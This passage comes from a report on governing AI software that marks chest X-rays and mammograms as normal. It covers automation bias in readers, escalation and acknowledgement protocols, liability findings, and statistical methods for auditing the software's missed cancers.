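The unaided round always came first, and readers apparently recalled patients less readily in the second round, whether the software had missed a cancer or raised a false alarm. A general reluctance to recall could therefore explain part of the fall in sensitivity. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers also had little experience working with AI. But the result agrees with Bernstein's experiment, which used false "normal" labels on chest X-rays.

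The evidence on time pressure comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. Half the images had a time limit. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after inaccurate AI advice. The time limit did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because hurried experts moved further towards the AI estimate. A department that counts only how often readers follow the AI could miss this increase in the size of errors.

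### Evidence that readers resist wrong advice or gain from the software

AI errors mislead some readers less than others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI, including some scans on which the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

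Readers may also be more sceptical of software than of colleagues. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who read after a human with those who read after AI. The odds of a second reader correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when that reading came from AI. Final accuracy was still lower with AI (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the software raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice reduced accuracy equally whether it was labelled as coming from AI or from a person. A trainee's inaccurate draft report could therefore mislead a supervisor just as inaccurate AI advice could.

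The software can also help on balance. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, found that accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the advice would help overall unless it was wrong more than about three-quarters of the time. Hall's *Mammography Study* (2025) reports that 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms distinguished cancer from normal tissue slightly better with AI and looked longer at the lesions, but their sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change significantly. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* cites a July 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. MASAI found more cancers with AI support in a real screening programme.

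Both sets of results can be true because the software helps readers when it marks disease they would have overlooked, but makes them less accurate when it misses disease they would have found without it. In AI-negative cases the software has marked nothing, so it can prevent false alarms but cannot help anyone find a cancer. An overall benefit like MASAI's is therefore a poor argument for signing AI-negative examinations quickly.

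Readers can also correct false alarms more easily than misses, because they only have to examine the marked area and dismiss it. To find something the software missed, they have to search the whole image without a prompt, which takes longer and is easier to skip.

### What the reader sees, and when

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, all of which a department can change. The most useful change is to have the reader record an opinion before seeing the system's output, as Pesapane's group recommends. In their results, a third of readings changed to match wrong advice even when the radiologist had looked at the image first, which is why the opinion has to be recorded.

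The system should save the reader's first opinion with their name and the time. An AI-positive result can then prompt a second look, as PRAIM's post-read alerts did, but an AI-negative result should not cancel a concern the reader has already recorded. This extends the upgrade-only rule to the reader's opinion. Readers then can't use an AI-negative result to dismiss a false alarm, as they seem to have done in Taib's study, so a screening programme with too many recalls might accept a different rule. Reading twice also takes longer, but a second reading is unnecessary when the first opinion is normal and the software agrees.

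Hiding the word "normal" is only a partial solution, because readers can also infer a negative result from the absence of marks. Taib's readers saw no such label, only an absence of marks where the software had missed the cancer. A film's place in the queue can be just as informative, since a reader who opens a list of AI-negative films knows the software's result for each one. To keep the first opinion independent, the department has to hide all AI output until the reader has saved that opinion, and mix AI-negative films with others. Mixing is harder if the worklist puts AI-positive films first, which is another disadvantage of reordering. Mixing should also keep readers more alert, since they would regularly see abnormal films. Neither Taib's nor Pesapane's experiment tested a mixed list, so a department that adopts one should measure whether it helps.

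Showing how reliable the software is in each case looks promising. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography system that sorts AI results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, and tells radiologists to rely on their own judgement for the uncertain ones. Readers' mean sensitivity was 61.7% alone, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with this system (93% elsewhere in the report). Specificity did not differ significantly. These are conference results, and the investigators want larger studies. One weakness is that when the software confidently misses a cancer, it labels the case a reliable negative, which gives readers even less reason to look for the cancer.

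The benefit of heat maps is also uncertain. In Pesapane's experiment, the rate of following wrong advice fell from 36.1% to 17.8% with heat maps, but that round came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* also notes that half of the mammograms showed cancer, far more than in screening. When the software misses a tumour, the map may not point to it. Pesapane warns that a map can make a wrong assessment more convincing, and advises readers to treat it as a prompt to look again.

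### What the system requires and records

The system should prevent bulk sign-off, the worst practice, by requiring the reader to open each examination and sign it separately. This adds a few seconds per case, and a reader can still click through a list one film at a time without studying the images.

A viewing log, which records when the reader opened the images and for how long, can reveal readings that were impossibly fast. A film signed after two seconds needs an explanation. The log is weaker evidence of attention. When Taib's readers looked at cancers the software had missed, their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 unaided. Over 25 seconds, that is less than one point fewer. A reader could miss twice as many cancers while the log showed an ordinary viewing time. A department should therefore use the log to find the impossibly fast readings, not as proof that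 the others were careful.

Every downgrade should have a written reason and a named authoriser. A clinician can read an image correctly and still make the wrong decision about the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the software. A form that recorded only the finding would not have revealed these errors.

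The record of any change in urgency should give the old and new levels, the reason, the time, who authorised the change, and whether the software's result was visible. The reason should add information to that result, such as "GP confirmed by phone that she ticked the wrong box". "AI normal" is inadequate because it only repeats the result. If the referral is urgent, the person trying to clear the list should not authorise the change.

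Written reasons can also show how readers use the software. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees explained why they had changed an assessment after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, some said the software had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the software. A department could list overlooked findings and trust in the software as separate choices on its form, and investigate if trust becomes a common reason.

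High-risk patients, such as those who have coughed blood or had cancer before, may justify a second reader, who should see neither the first reader's opinion nor the software's result. Taib's figures suggest that one reader would find 71% of the cancers the software missed if working without its output, but 39% if working with it. Two readers who both used the output would together find 63% (1 − 0.61²) if their errors were independent, which is still fewer than one unaided reader would find. In practice they would probably do worse, because both would tend to miss the same subtle tumours.

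Finally, a department can test radiologists' attention by inserting stored films with known abnormalities into the list. The AI's own misses are too rare for this purpose. At Storey's rate, a radiologist who signs 200 AI-negative films a day would see about ten significant misses in 20 working days, and the department wouldn't know which films they were. Four test films a day would give 80 known cases over the same period. If the radiologist found 72 of them, the estimated detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 95%.

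The best test films are those the software wrongly passed as normal in the department's silent trial, because they resemble the errors the reader is there to catch. Staff should know that the list contains test films but not which they are, and the system must remove each one before its report reaches a real patient's record. Readers who expect tests may look harder than they otherwise would. This extra attention is a benefit while the tests continue, but it means the results would overstate how carefully staff would read if the tests stopped.

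### Two hundred examinations in an hour

Suppose a radiologist has one hour to sign 200 chest X-rays that an AI has marked negative. That leaves 18 seconds for each, including the time to open the images and sign the report. The radiologist can check the patient's name and the view, and notice a large mass or a collapsed lung, but doesn't have time to also read the request, compare an earlier film and search the places where tumours are easily missed, such as behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs.

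PRAIM's radiologists did read this fast, taking a median of 16 seconds on mammograms labelled normal, but two of them read each one. The table compares 18 seconds with reading times from other studies.

| Basis | Seconds per examination | Examinations in an hour | Hours for 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 18 | 200 | 1.0 |
| Mammograms without AI marks, Taib's study | 25 | 144 | 1.4 |
| Normal chest X-rays read unaided, Sridharan's study | 120 | 30 | 6.7 |
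| All chest X-rays, read with AI | 160 | 22 | 8.9 |
| All chest X-rays, read unaided | 189 | 19 | 10.5 |

The mammography time comes from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The last two rows come from a trial, described by RSNA, with 22 radiologists and nearly 12,000 films. Those rows include abnormal films, which take longer to report, so two minutes is a fairer estimate for a list of mostly normal films.

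Reading 200 films at two minutes each takes 6.7 hours. If 20 of the patients are at high risk and need a second reader, the second readings add 40 minutes, and four test films add another eight. That makes about seven and a half hours, a full working day for one radiologist. A department with only one hour available can properly read about 30 films. The rest should stay on the worklist as unread, even if that makes the backlog look worse.

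Signing the other 170 unread would be worse in one respect than openly closing them unread. The patients would get the same care, but the record would wrongly show that a radiologist had checked their films. GPs would trust the reports too much, and auditors would count the software's misses as human ones. At Storey's rate, 200 films a day for 250 days would include about 125 significant misses. Each drop of 10 percentage points in the share that readers catch would mean 12 or 13 more patients a year getting a false normal report.

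### What the signatory answers for

A radiologist who signs after 18 seconds takes on the same responsibility as one who reads for two minutes. By signing, a clinician adopts the report as a professional opinion and states that they have looked at the image. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that traditional legal doctrine holds clinicians liable for errors, though sharing decisions with software complicates this. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the UK and Ireland, found in 2020 that courts seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for an AI system's harmful error, while 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

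Agreement between the software and the radiologist may not help the radiologist much in court. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an experiment in which 652 mock jurors read about a missed brain bleed and 682 read about a missed cancer. The table shows the percentage who sided with the patient against the radiologist.

| What the mock jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
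|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, so a radiologist who approved a wrong "normal" result could expect no clear benefit from having agreed with the software. Telling jurors the error rate did help the defence. The 1% in the third row is the miss rate among AI-negative cases, so a department that measures this rate in a silent trial may also help its radiologists' defence.

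Jurors were harshest when the software had found the abnormality. This could push radiologists to accept every alarm, which would protect them but lead to unnecessary tests. A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, suggests that reading the scan both before and after seeing the AI result is a better defence. Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

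This supports recording an opinion first, but only for AI-positive cases. With AI-negative cases, the usual danger is that the software has missed an abnormality, and AJMC (2026) reports that nobody yet knows whether two readings would reduce liability when that happens.

Real cases may also turn out differently. The mock jurors answered after reading a short description, without hearing expert witnesses or debating with other jurors. In England, a judge normally decides a clinical negligence claim, and in Germany, court-appointed experts have great influence. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) therefore surveyed 248 German physicians, as well as members of the public in Germany and the United States, about a case involving a chemotherapy dose. All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept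 AI advice that matched standard care than to reject it. When the advice departed from standard care, they judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. If the same holds for imaging, people might judge a clinician who skipped a standard human reading on the software's advice no more harshly than one who rejected that advice. But an opinion survey about a drug dose is weak evidence of how a court would treat an X-ray that no clinician had read.

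## Escalating disagreements, failures and new concerns

A radiologist's disagreement with the software helps the patient only if someone acts on it. The same is true of a GP's continuing worry after a normal result, or a relative's call to ask whether anyone has looked at the film. The radiologist, GP and relative each need to know whom to contact, how soon to expect an answer and whom to try next if none comes.

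### Routes for six triggers

The table lists a suggested route for each trigger in a chest X-ray service. The time limits are suggestions for a local protocol, not national standards. The duty radiologist is the radiologist answering queries that day. The results team is a group of hospital staff who chase reports that nobody has acted on. *Alerts and notification of imaging reports* (Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, 2022) calls it the Results Coordination Team and says it should be available from at least 9:00 to 17:00, seven days a week.

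| Trigger | Who receives it | Time limit | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-positive film with a normal human report | A second reader | One hour for a possible emergency, next working day for a possible cancer | The duty radiologist reads the film |
| AI-negative film, but the reader or referrer is concerned | The reader reports the finding as usual; a referrer phones the duty radiologist | Same day | The results team phones the consultant in charge |
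| Missing output or technical failure | The ordinary worklist; also the software's named owner if several films fail | The film's original deadline | The duty radiologist takes over the list of exceptions |
| Symptoms persist or worsen after a normal result | The GP, who asks the duty radiologist for a human reading | Same day for a worrying symptom, otherwise two working days | The GP refers the patient to a specialist without waiting |
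| A patient or relative questions the result | The referrer | Two working days, or the same day if the patient is worse | The results team requests a human reading itself |
| A later image casts doubt on a closed case | The reader of the later image, who reopens the case | Five working days for the old film; the new finding keeps its own deadline | The clinical director assigns a reader |

Few departments could reread every AI-positive film that was reported as normal. In the trial by Storey and colleagues, roughly 21,700 of the 63,083 films fell into this group, and rereading them at two minutes each would take about 720 hours. The protocol should therefore limit rereads to a short list of findings with high scores. PRAIM's post-read alerts are a workable model. Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists saw them on fewer than 1% of mammograms.

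A reader who sees something suspicious on an image that AI software marked negative should be able to escalate it without first proving the software wrong. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists and the software independently assessed mammograms from 15,356 women. The software missed 13 of the 115 cancers found, including four that were triple-negative, a type that tends to be aggressive.

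Films without a valid result keep their original urgency, but a service that has replaced a reader with software also needs a spare human reader for them. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software could not assess 8.7% of women, for reasons such as breast implants or an unusual number of images. Each of these women would need two human readers. If many results are missing at once, the software's owner must decide whether to suspend it for the whole service.

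Patient Safety Learning's *Missed detection of lung cancer on chest X-rays* (2021) summarises an official investigation into the case of a patient who saw a GP many times and had three chest X-rays, but no one identified the possible cancer from the films. The diagnosis came eight months late. When a patient returns with the same symptom, a person should reread the earlier films and decide whether to order a CT scan or refer the patient. Running the same software on a new film is a poor substitute because it may miss the same tumour again.

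Patients need their own way to escalate concerns because they may be the only people who know that they are getting worse. NHS England's *Guidance on patient digital notification of diagnostic imaging reports* recommends releasing reports to patients automatically four weeks after sign-off, with a note that directs questions to the referrer. Directing questions to the referrer works only if the referrer can obtain a human reading. The report should also state whether a person has looked at the image, because patients who assume that someone has are unlikely to ask for a human reading.

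### Arbitration and the cancers it dismisses

Arbitration settles a disagreement between readers. A third reader may decide alone, or the first two may discuss the case and consult a third if they can't agree. Norway's breast screening programme uses the second method. Two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). If either gives a score of 2 or more, the examination goes to consensus, where the radiologists decide whether to recall the woman.

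Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, studied 487,118 women in that programme. Radiologists dismissed 30,242 of about 50,000 examinations at consensus. Within two years, 117 of the dismissed women (about 1 in 260) had an interval cancer, compared with about 1 in 600 of the women whom both radiologists had scored as normal. The next screen found cancer in another 277 dismissed women, though not all the women in the study had a next screen. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports a similar pattern in a Swiss programme, where radiologists had discussed 26.1% of interval cancers at consensus after the previous screen. They had investigated about half of these further without finding the cancer.

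Recalling everyone flagged by either reader would have avoided some of these delays but raised recalls in Norway two and a half times. Ignoring concerns raised by only one reader would have been worse, because 23% of the cancers found by screening had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists.

Radiologists seem more likely to dismiss a finding flagged only by software than one flagged only by a colleague. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women. In consensus review, radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the software and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Of the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the software had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged only by one radiologist. The cancer rate among the dismissed software flags may be lower than 22%,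 because radiologists presumably recalled the most convincing cases. The investigators had not yet analysed interval cancers among the dismissed cases.

In the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, consensus recalled more of these cases and a smaller share had cancer. The software alone sent 861 additional cases to consensus, which led to 149 more recalls and the detection of 10 more cancers. Nobody investigated the other 712 women further, so the study counted them as free of cancer, and the number of cancers missed among them is unknown.

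Warren and colleagues could count such misses because they used old mammograms from two London centres, with more than three years of follow-up. They replaced the second reader's opinion with the software's and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate again. The pairs dismissed 2,400 cases that the software had flagged, and 93 of the women, about 1 in 26, had cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, another 28 appeared before the next screening, and that screening found the other 52. One centre sent every recall to arbitration, so the first reader may have flagged some of the 93 as well.

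A recall might not have found all 93 cancers. Experts had recorded the location of 84, and the software had marked the wrong place in 36 of those. In another 20, it had marked the cancer but also at least one harmless area. Overruling the software also spared about 25 women a false alarm for every cancer dismissed, so accepting all its flags would be hard to justify. But arbitration removed most of the software's early warnings. The first reader or the software had flagged 32% of the interval cancers, and only 9% were still marked for recall after arbitration.

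Arbitrators should therefore examine each marked area, compare it with earlier images and, if they dismiss it, write down a reason that someone can check later, such as "unchanged since 2023". The service also needs to compare its arbitrators. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the share of cases recalled at arbitration ranged from 0% to 100% across 81 pairs of first readers, although the extremes came from pairs with few cases. Hiding who raised the concern might also help, but Warren's study did not test this because its arbitrators could tell the software's marks from a reader's.

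Arbitration also takes time, and at the London centre that arbitrated only disagreements, replacing a reader with software raised the number of arbitrations from 891 to 2,158. Breast screening services can hold these cases for a meeting, but a chest X-ray with a possible cancer needs a third reader the same day. The case should keep the higher urgency until that reader decides.

### Acknowledgement as a separate step

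In 2019 the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) investigated the case of a 76-year-old woman whose chest X-ray showed a possible lung cancer. She had left the cardiac ward before the report was ready. According to the Society of Radiographers' *Communication failures put patients at risk* (2019), letters to the cardiac team and her GP did not arrive, and nobody acted on an email that did. She went without treatment for more than three months. Patient Safety Learning's *Investigation into failures in communication or follow-up of unexpected significant radiological findings* (2019) adds that she died just over two months after her diagnosis.

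The radiology department had found the disease and sent the result, so more accurate reading would not have helped her. Her case was not rare. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Unlocking Solutions in Imaging* found that in half of the cases it reviewed, national guidelines on reporting unexpected findings had not been followed. In New Zealand, the Health and Disability Commissioner's *Opinion 19HDC00851* (2020) concerned a man whose lung lesion was found during a hospital stay after an accident, and stressed the need for a process to follow up such findings.

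HSIB recommended a monitored acknowledgement system, in which someone checks whether the recipient has confirmed receipt. Such a system should record separately when the alert was sent, when a named clinician accepted responsibility for it, and what that clinician did. An automatic "message opened" receipt doesn't show that a clinician has accepted responsibility or acted. The Royal College of Radiologists sets an audit target for clinicians to read and act appropriately on 100% of alerted reports, and expects a note in the patient's record if no action is necessary.

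The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges recommends three alerts:

- CANCER, for a new cancer or a new recurrence, even if the referrer expected it;
- CRITICAL, for a finding that may cause immediate harm, such as a tension pneumothorax;
- ADDITION, for a change to an earlier report that may alter the patient's care.

If the patient needs immediate treatment, someone should also phone the clinician. The results team can tell the clinician that an urgent report is ready, but the radiologist should call directly when the finding is life-threatening or the team is off duty. Every imaging request therefore needs a contact who can be reached at night. The caller records who took the message.

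For other alerts, the Academy considers 48 hours a reasonable wait before escalation, though urgent cases may need a shorter one. One UK system it describes sends reminders every 24 hours and contacts the head of the clinical service only after 96 hours, which is a long time for a patient whose first result was already wrong. A recipient who no longer looks after the patient must act on the alert or redirect it, and the new recipient should acknowledge it too. Otherwise a redirected alert can be lost, as the letters were in the HSIB case.

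The Academy also cites a European concern that referrers who rely on alerts may assume every other report is normal. Automated normal results make that assumption more tempting, so the hospital should track acknowledgement of all reports, including those without an alert.

### Reopening a closed case

Any radiologist, reporting radiographer or clinician caring for the patient should be able to reopen a case without a committee's approval. Patients and relatives can do so through the referrer or the results team. An unnecessary rereading takes only a few minutes, so the person asking should only have to give a reason and an urgency level.

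The original images then return to the worklist as a new task for a human reader, together with any earlier and later images. The current concern determines the urgency, and waiting time runs from the request. The worklist must ignore the old AI-negative result, or the images may go back to the bottom. The software must also not be able to close the case again. The reader should record an opinion before seeing the automated result, as in any other independent check.

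The new report needs an ADDITION alert if it could change the patient's care, and the reader may add CANCER or CRITICAL. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) require formal version control once anyone else has opened a report, with a record of the amendment and a notice to relevant users. They set no separate procedure for an automated result that turns out to be wrong, so the hospital has to write one.

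The hospital should keep the automated result, because deleting it would hide what the GP knew at the time. A label across the top could read: "Superseded on 17 March by Dr Shah's report. No person had read this image before that date." The label has to appear everywhere the result was sent, including the GP's system and the patient's app. If the correction stays in the radiology system, the GP will still see "normal" in the patient's record.

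The referrer or the team caring for the patient should explain the new result, since the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges considers them best placed to do so sensitively. The Academy advises keeping alerted reports out of patients' online records until the referrer releases them or an agreed time has passed. The hospital's duty of candour, its obligation to be open with patients about harmful errors, may also apply. If the second reading also finds the film normal, the patient should be told so, and told what will happen about the symptoms.

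### One case from X-ray to CT

Suppose a 62-year-old woman has a chest X-ray for a cough in a country that allows software to close normal films unread. In the UK, a person would have to read the same film, so a later call from her GP would either bring forward the first reading or prompt a second.

| Time | What should happen | Where it could stall | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 10:05 | The software issues a normal result; the GP books a review for day 14 | The GP books no review and the patient takes "normal" as final | No radiology timer |
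| Day 14, 09:30 | She is still coughing and has lost weight; the GP refers her urgently and requests a human reading | The request goes to an inbox that nobody watches | After 1 hour without acknowledgement, the results team phones the duty radiologist |
| Day 14, 10:00 | The film returns to the worklist as urgent | The old AI-negative result sends it to the bottom | After 3 hours, the film moves to the front and the duty radiologist gets an alert |
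| Day 14, 12:00 | A radiologist sees a shadow behind the heart, phones the GP, sends the alerts and requests CT | The GP's practice does not answer | After 2 hours, the results team phones the practice's urgent contact |
| Day 14, 14:00 | The GP tells the patient, and the CT department offers a scan the next morning | There is no free slot, or nobody can reach the patient | After 24 hours without a booking, the head of CT takes over; the scan is due within 72 hours |
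| Day 15 | She has the scan, and the report goes to the GP and the chest clinic | Nobody acknowledges the CT report | The 2-hour timer runs again |
| Day 28 | The hospital withholds the original report, which was due for automatic release | The patient receives a "normal" report after her CT | The "superseded" label blocks the release |

The 72 hours match England's lung cancer pathway. One UK service described by the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges scans patients immediately after a suspicious X-ray and arranges for them to see a respiratory physician that day. A hospital with that capacity could remove the booking step, which is one point where a case might be delayed.

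If the request, the reading and the call to the GP all stalled, these timers would add six hours in total before someone intervened. With the Academy's 48-hour interval at each step, the delay would be six days. Shorter timers produce more phone calls, so they should apply only to reopened cases and other urgent work.

None of the timers covers the first two weeks, because the radiology system doesn't mark closed cases with a negative AI result as unfinished. The only safeguard in that period is the GP's booked review, which depends on the patient attending. If a human reader had found the image normal on day 14, that would not have cancelled the GP's referral.

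## Auditing the cases the software called normal

People rarely escalate a normal result because they seldom doubt it. A tumour missed on an unread film usually stays hidden until the patient becomes ill or has another scan, so a hospital has to check AI-negative cases to learn how many of those patients have disease.

### Why incident reports miss these errors

Incident reporting works best for failures that somebody notices, such as a scanner that stops during an examination. In the United States, manufacturers, importers and health facilities must report certain adverse events to the FDA, which publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

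Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023. They state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but in their breakdown by product code, the four largest codes account for 82%. The code for radiology triage software has only two reports, while the codes for a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor have 594 between them. By contrast, Storey and colleagues checked for misses and found 31 clinically significant ones at five hospital sites in one year.

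Even recalled devices may have no reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 devices and found nothing about 826 of them. Of those 826 devices, 22 were recalled, just over half of the 43 recalled devices in the study. The search used product and manufacturer names, so it may have missed some reports.

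The reporting system is also poorly suited to diagnostic errors. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that puts a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient is healthy, nobody can tell from that one case whether the software malfunctioned. If it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is clearly wrong, but no individual report would show it. Similarly, software with 95% sensitivity should miss about one tumour in 20, so a single miss is consistent with it working as described. Detecting twice the expected number of misses requires a count and a denominator, but MAUDE does not record how often anyone uses a device. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in health care, finds no estimate of AI-related harm in the literature that has a proper denominator.

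### Four places to look for misses

Rereading a random sample of AI-negative cases is the most direct way to estimate the miss rate among all of them. The auditor should use random numbers to draw the sample from the complete list, and mix in AI-positive films so that the reader cannot guess the software's result. The main weakness is that the reader can miss the same disease the software missed, or the disease may not show on the film. Significant misses are also rare, so most rereads will not turn one up.

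Targeted rereading finds more misses per hour than random rereading. The department picks cases where a miss is more likely or would matter more, such as those of patients who coughed up blood, those that scored just below the threshold, or those from groups with too few films in the silent trial. But a sample of near-threshold cases will never include a tumour that the software scored close to zero. The miss rate among targeted cases is also a poor guide to the rate among the others.

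Comparing the software's results with existing reports costs least and covers every film that a person has read. It misses the same kinds of errors as it does in a silent trial, and it misses more of them once radiologists can see the software's output. If they start to miss what the software misses, as Taib's readers did, agreement rises even though accuracy has fallen. Once people stop reading AI-negative cases, those cases have no human report to compare with.

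Linking cases to later scans, pathology results and cancer registries can find disease that everyone missed, as it did for 33 people in LungIMPACT. But this takes months or years and loses patients who move away. It also misses conditions that no registry records, such as a pneumonia that cleared or a fracture that healed.

A later diagnosis does not prove that the disease was visible on the earlier film. Someone has to reread that film, preferably mixed in with normal films and without knowing which patient became ill, because a faint shadow looks obvious to a reader who knows where the tumour was.

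### Verification bias

Patients with an AI-positive result usually have more tests than patients with an AI-negative one, so doctors find more of the disease among them. This is verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* distinguishes partial verification, in which some patients never have the definitive test, from differential verification, in which some have a weaker test instead. A well-known study of lung scans for blood clots had differential verification. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive X-ray of the lung arteries. For the other 74, the investigators relied on follow-up that showed no evidence of a clot.

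Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 patients have a disease, and the software flags 900 of them and misses 100. Every patient the software flags gets a CT scan, but only 5% of the others do. CT then finds about five of the 100 missed cases, so the software's sensitivity appears to be 900 out of 905, or 99.4%, when it is really 90%.

Only one in 20 AI-negative patients had a CT scan, but counting each miss found by CT as 20 is accurate only if doctors chose those patients at random. They will have scanned the ones with worrying symptoms, so this correction would exaggerate the number of misses. It is also unreliable when the numbers are small. With 10,000 patients instead of 100,000, CT would most likely reveal no misses or one, and the corrected sensitivity would be 100% or 82%, respectively. Cronin and Vickers (2008) showed the same instability with simulated data in *Statistical methods to correct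 for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. When they varied the number of misses found from zero to four, the corrected accuracy ranged from 0.550 to 0.852, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

Giving CT scans to a random sample of AI-negative patients would avoid the bias that arises when symptoms determine whose results are checked, but it would expose healthy people to radiation. Rereading a random sample of films is the practical substitute. It also avoids this bias, though rereading is a weaker test than CT.

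### Interval cancers as an audit measure

Breast screening suits linkage because registries record cancers and programmes invite the same women again, but researchers often skip this step. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, identifies verification bias as their main limitation and reports that only seven linked women with negative results to a cancer registry. Elsewhere it counts 11 studies as including interval cancers, so it is unclear exactly how many used linkage.

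A single service will struggle to detect a change in its interval cancer rate. The AI group in MASAI had 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women over two years. At that rate, a service screening 20,000 women would expect about 31, but chance alone could produce anything from about 20 to 42, so a real increase of a third could easily go unnoticed. Rates are therefore most useful for national programmes or groups of services.

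A local service can learn more by reviewing each interval cancer. It retrieves the earlier mammogram, the software's score and the readers' opinions, and asks two radiologists whether the cancer was visible on that mammogram. If it was visible and the software had classed the mammogram as negative, the software missed it. The service should review cancers found at the next screen in the same way, since these made up more than half of the dismissed cancers in Warren's study.

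### How many cases to reread

Suppose the auditors reread *n* random AI-negative cases and find no misses. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher miss rate, the auditors would have found at least one miss more than 95% of the time, so 3 ÷ *n* is the upper 95% limit on the miss rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which urges surgeons to learn this "rule of three", credits it to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley.

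The table applies the rule to a department with 12,000 AI-negative films a year and a true miss rate of 0.25%, or 30 misses a year. That rate is close to the one in Storey's trial. The last column assumes two minutes per film.

| Films reread | Misses expected | Chance of finding none | Upper limit if none found | Misses a year still possible | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (1%) | 0.3 | 74% | 2.5% | 300 | 4 hours |
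| 600 (5%) | 1.5 | 22% | 0.5% | 60 | 20 hours |
| 1,200 (10%) | 3 | 5% | 0.25% | 30 | 40 hours |
| 3,000 (25%) | 7.5 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 12 | 100 hours |

A 5% sample has a 22% chance of finding none of the 30 misses. Finding none would still be compatible with 60 misses a year, twice the true number.

Requiring 1,200 films without a miss to exclude a miss rate of 0.25% is a harsh test, because software with a true rate of only 0.05% would produce at least one miss in 45% of such samples. A department can instead read more films and tolerate a few misses. The upper limit on the miss rate is about 4.7 ÷ *n* after one miss and 6.3 ÷ *n* after two, where *n* is the number of films read. With 2,520 films, the department can accept up to two misses and still exclude 0.25%, and software with a true rate of 0.05% would pass 87% of the time.

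These figures assume that the auditors catch every miss. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was when a count is zero. In Taib's study, unaided readers found 71% of the cancers that the software had missed on mammograms. If the auditors do no better, finding no misses in 1,200 films excludes only miss rates above 0.35%. A second independent reader would help but would double the cost.

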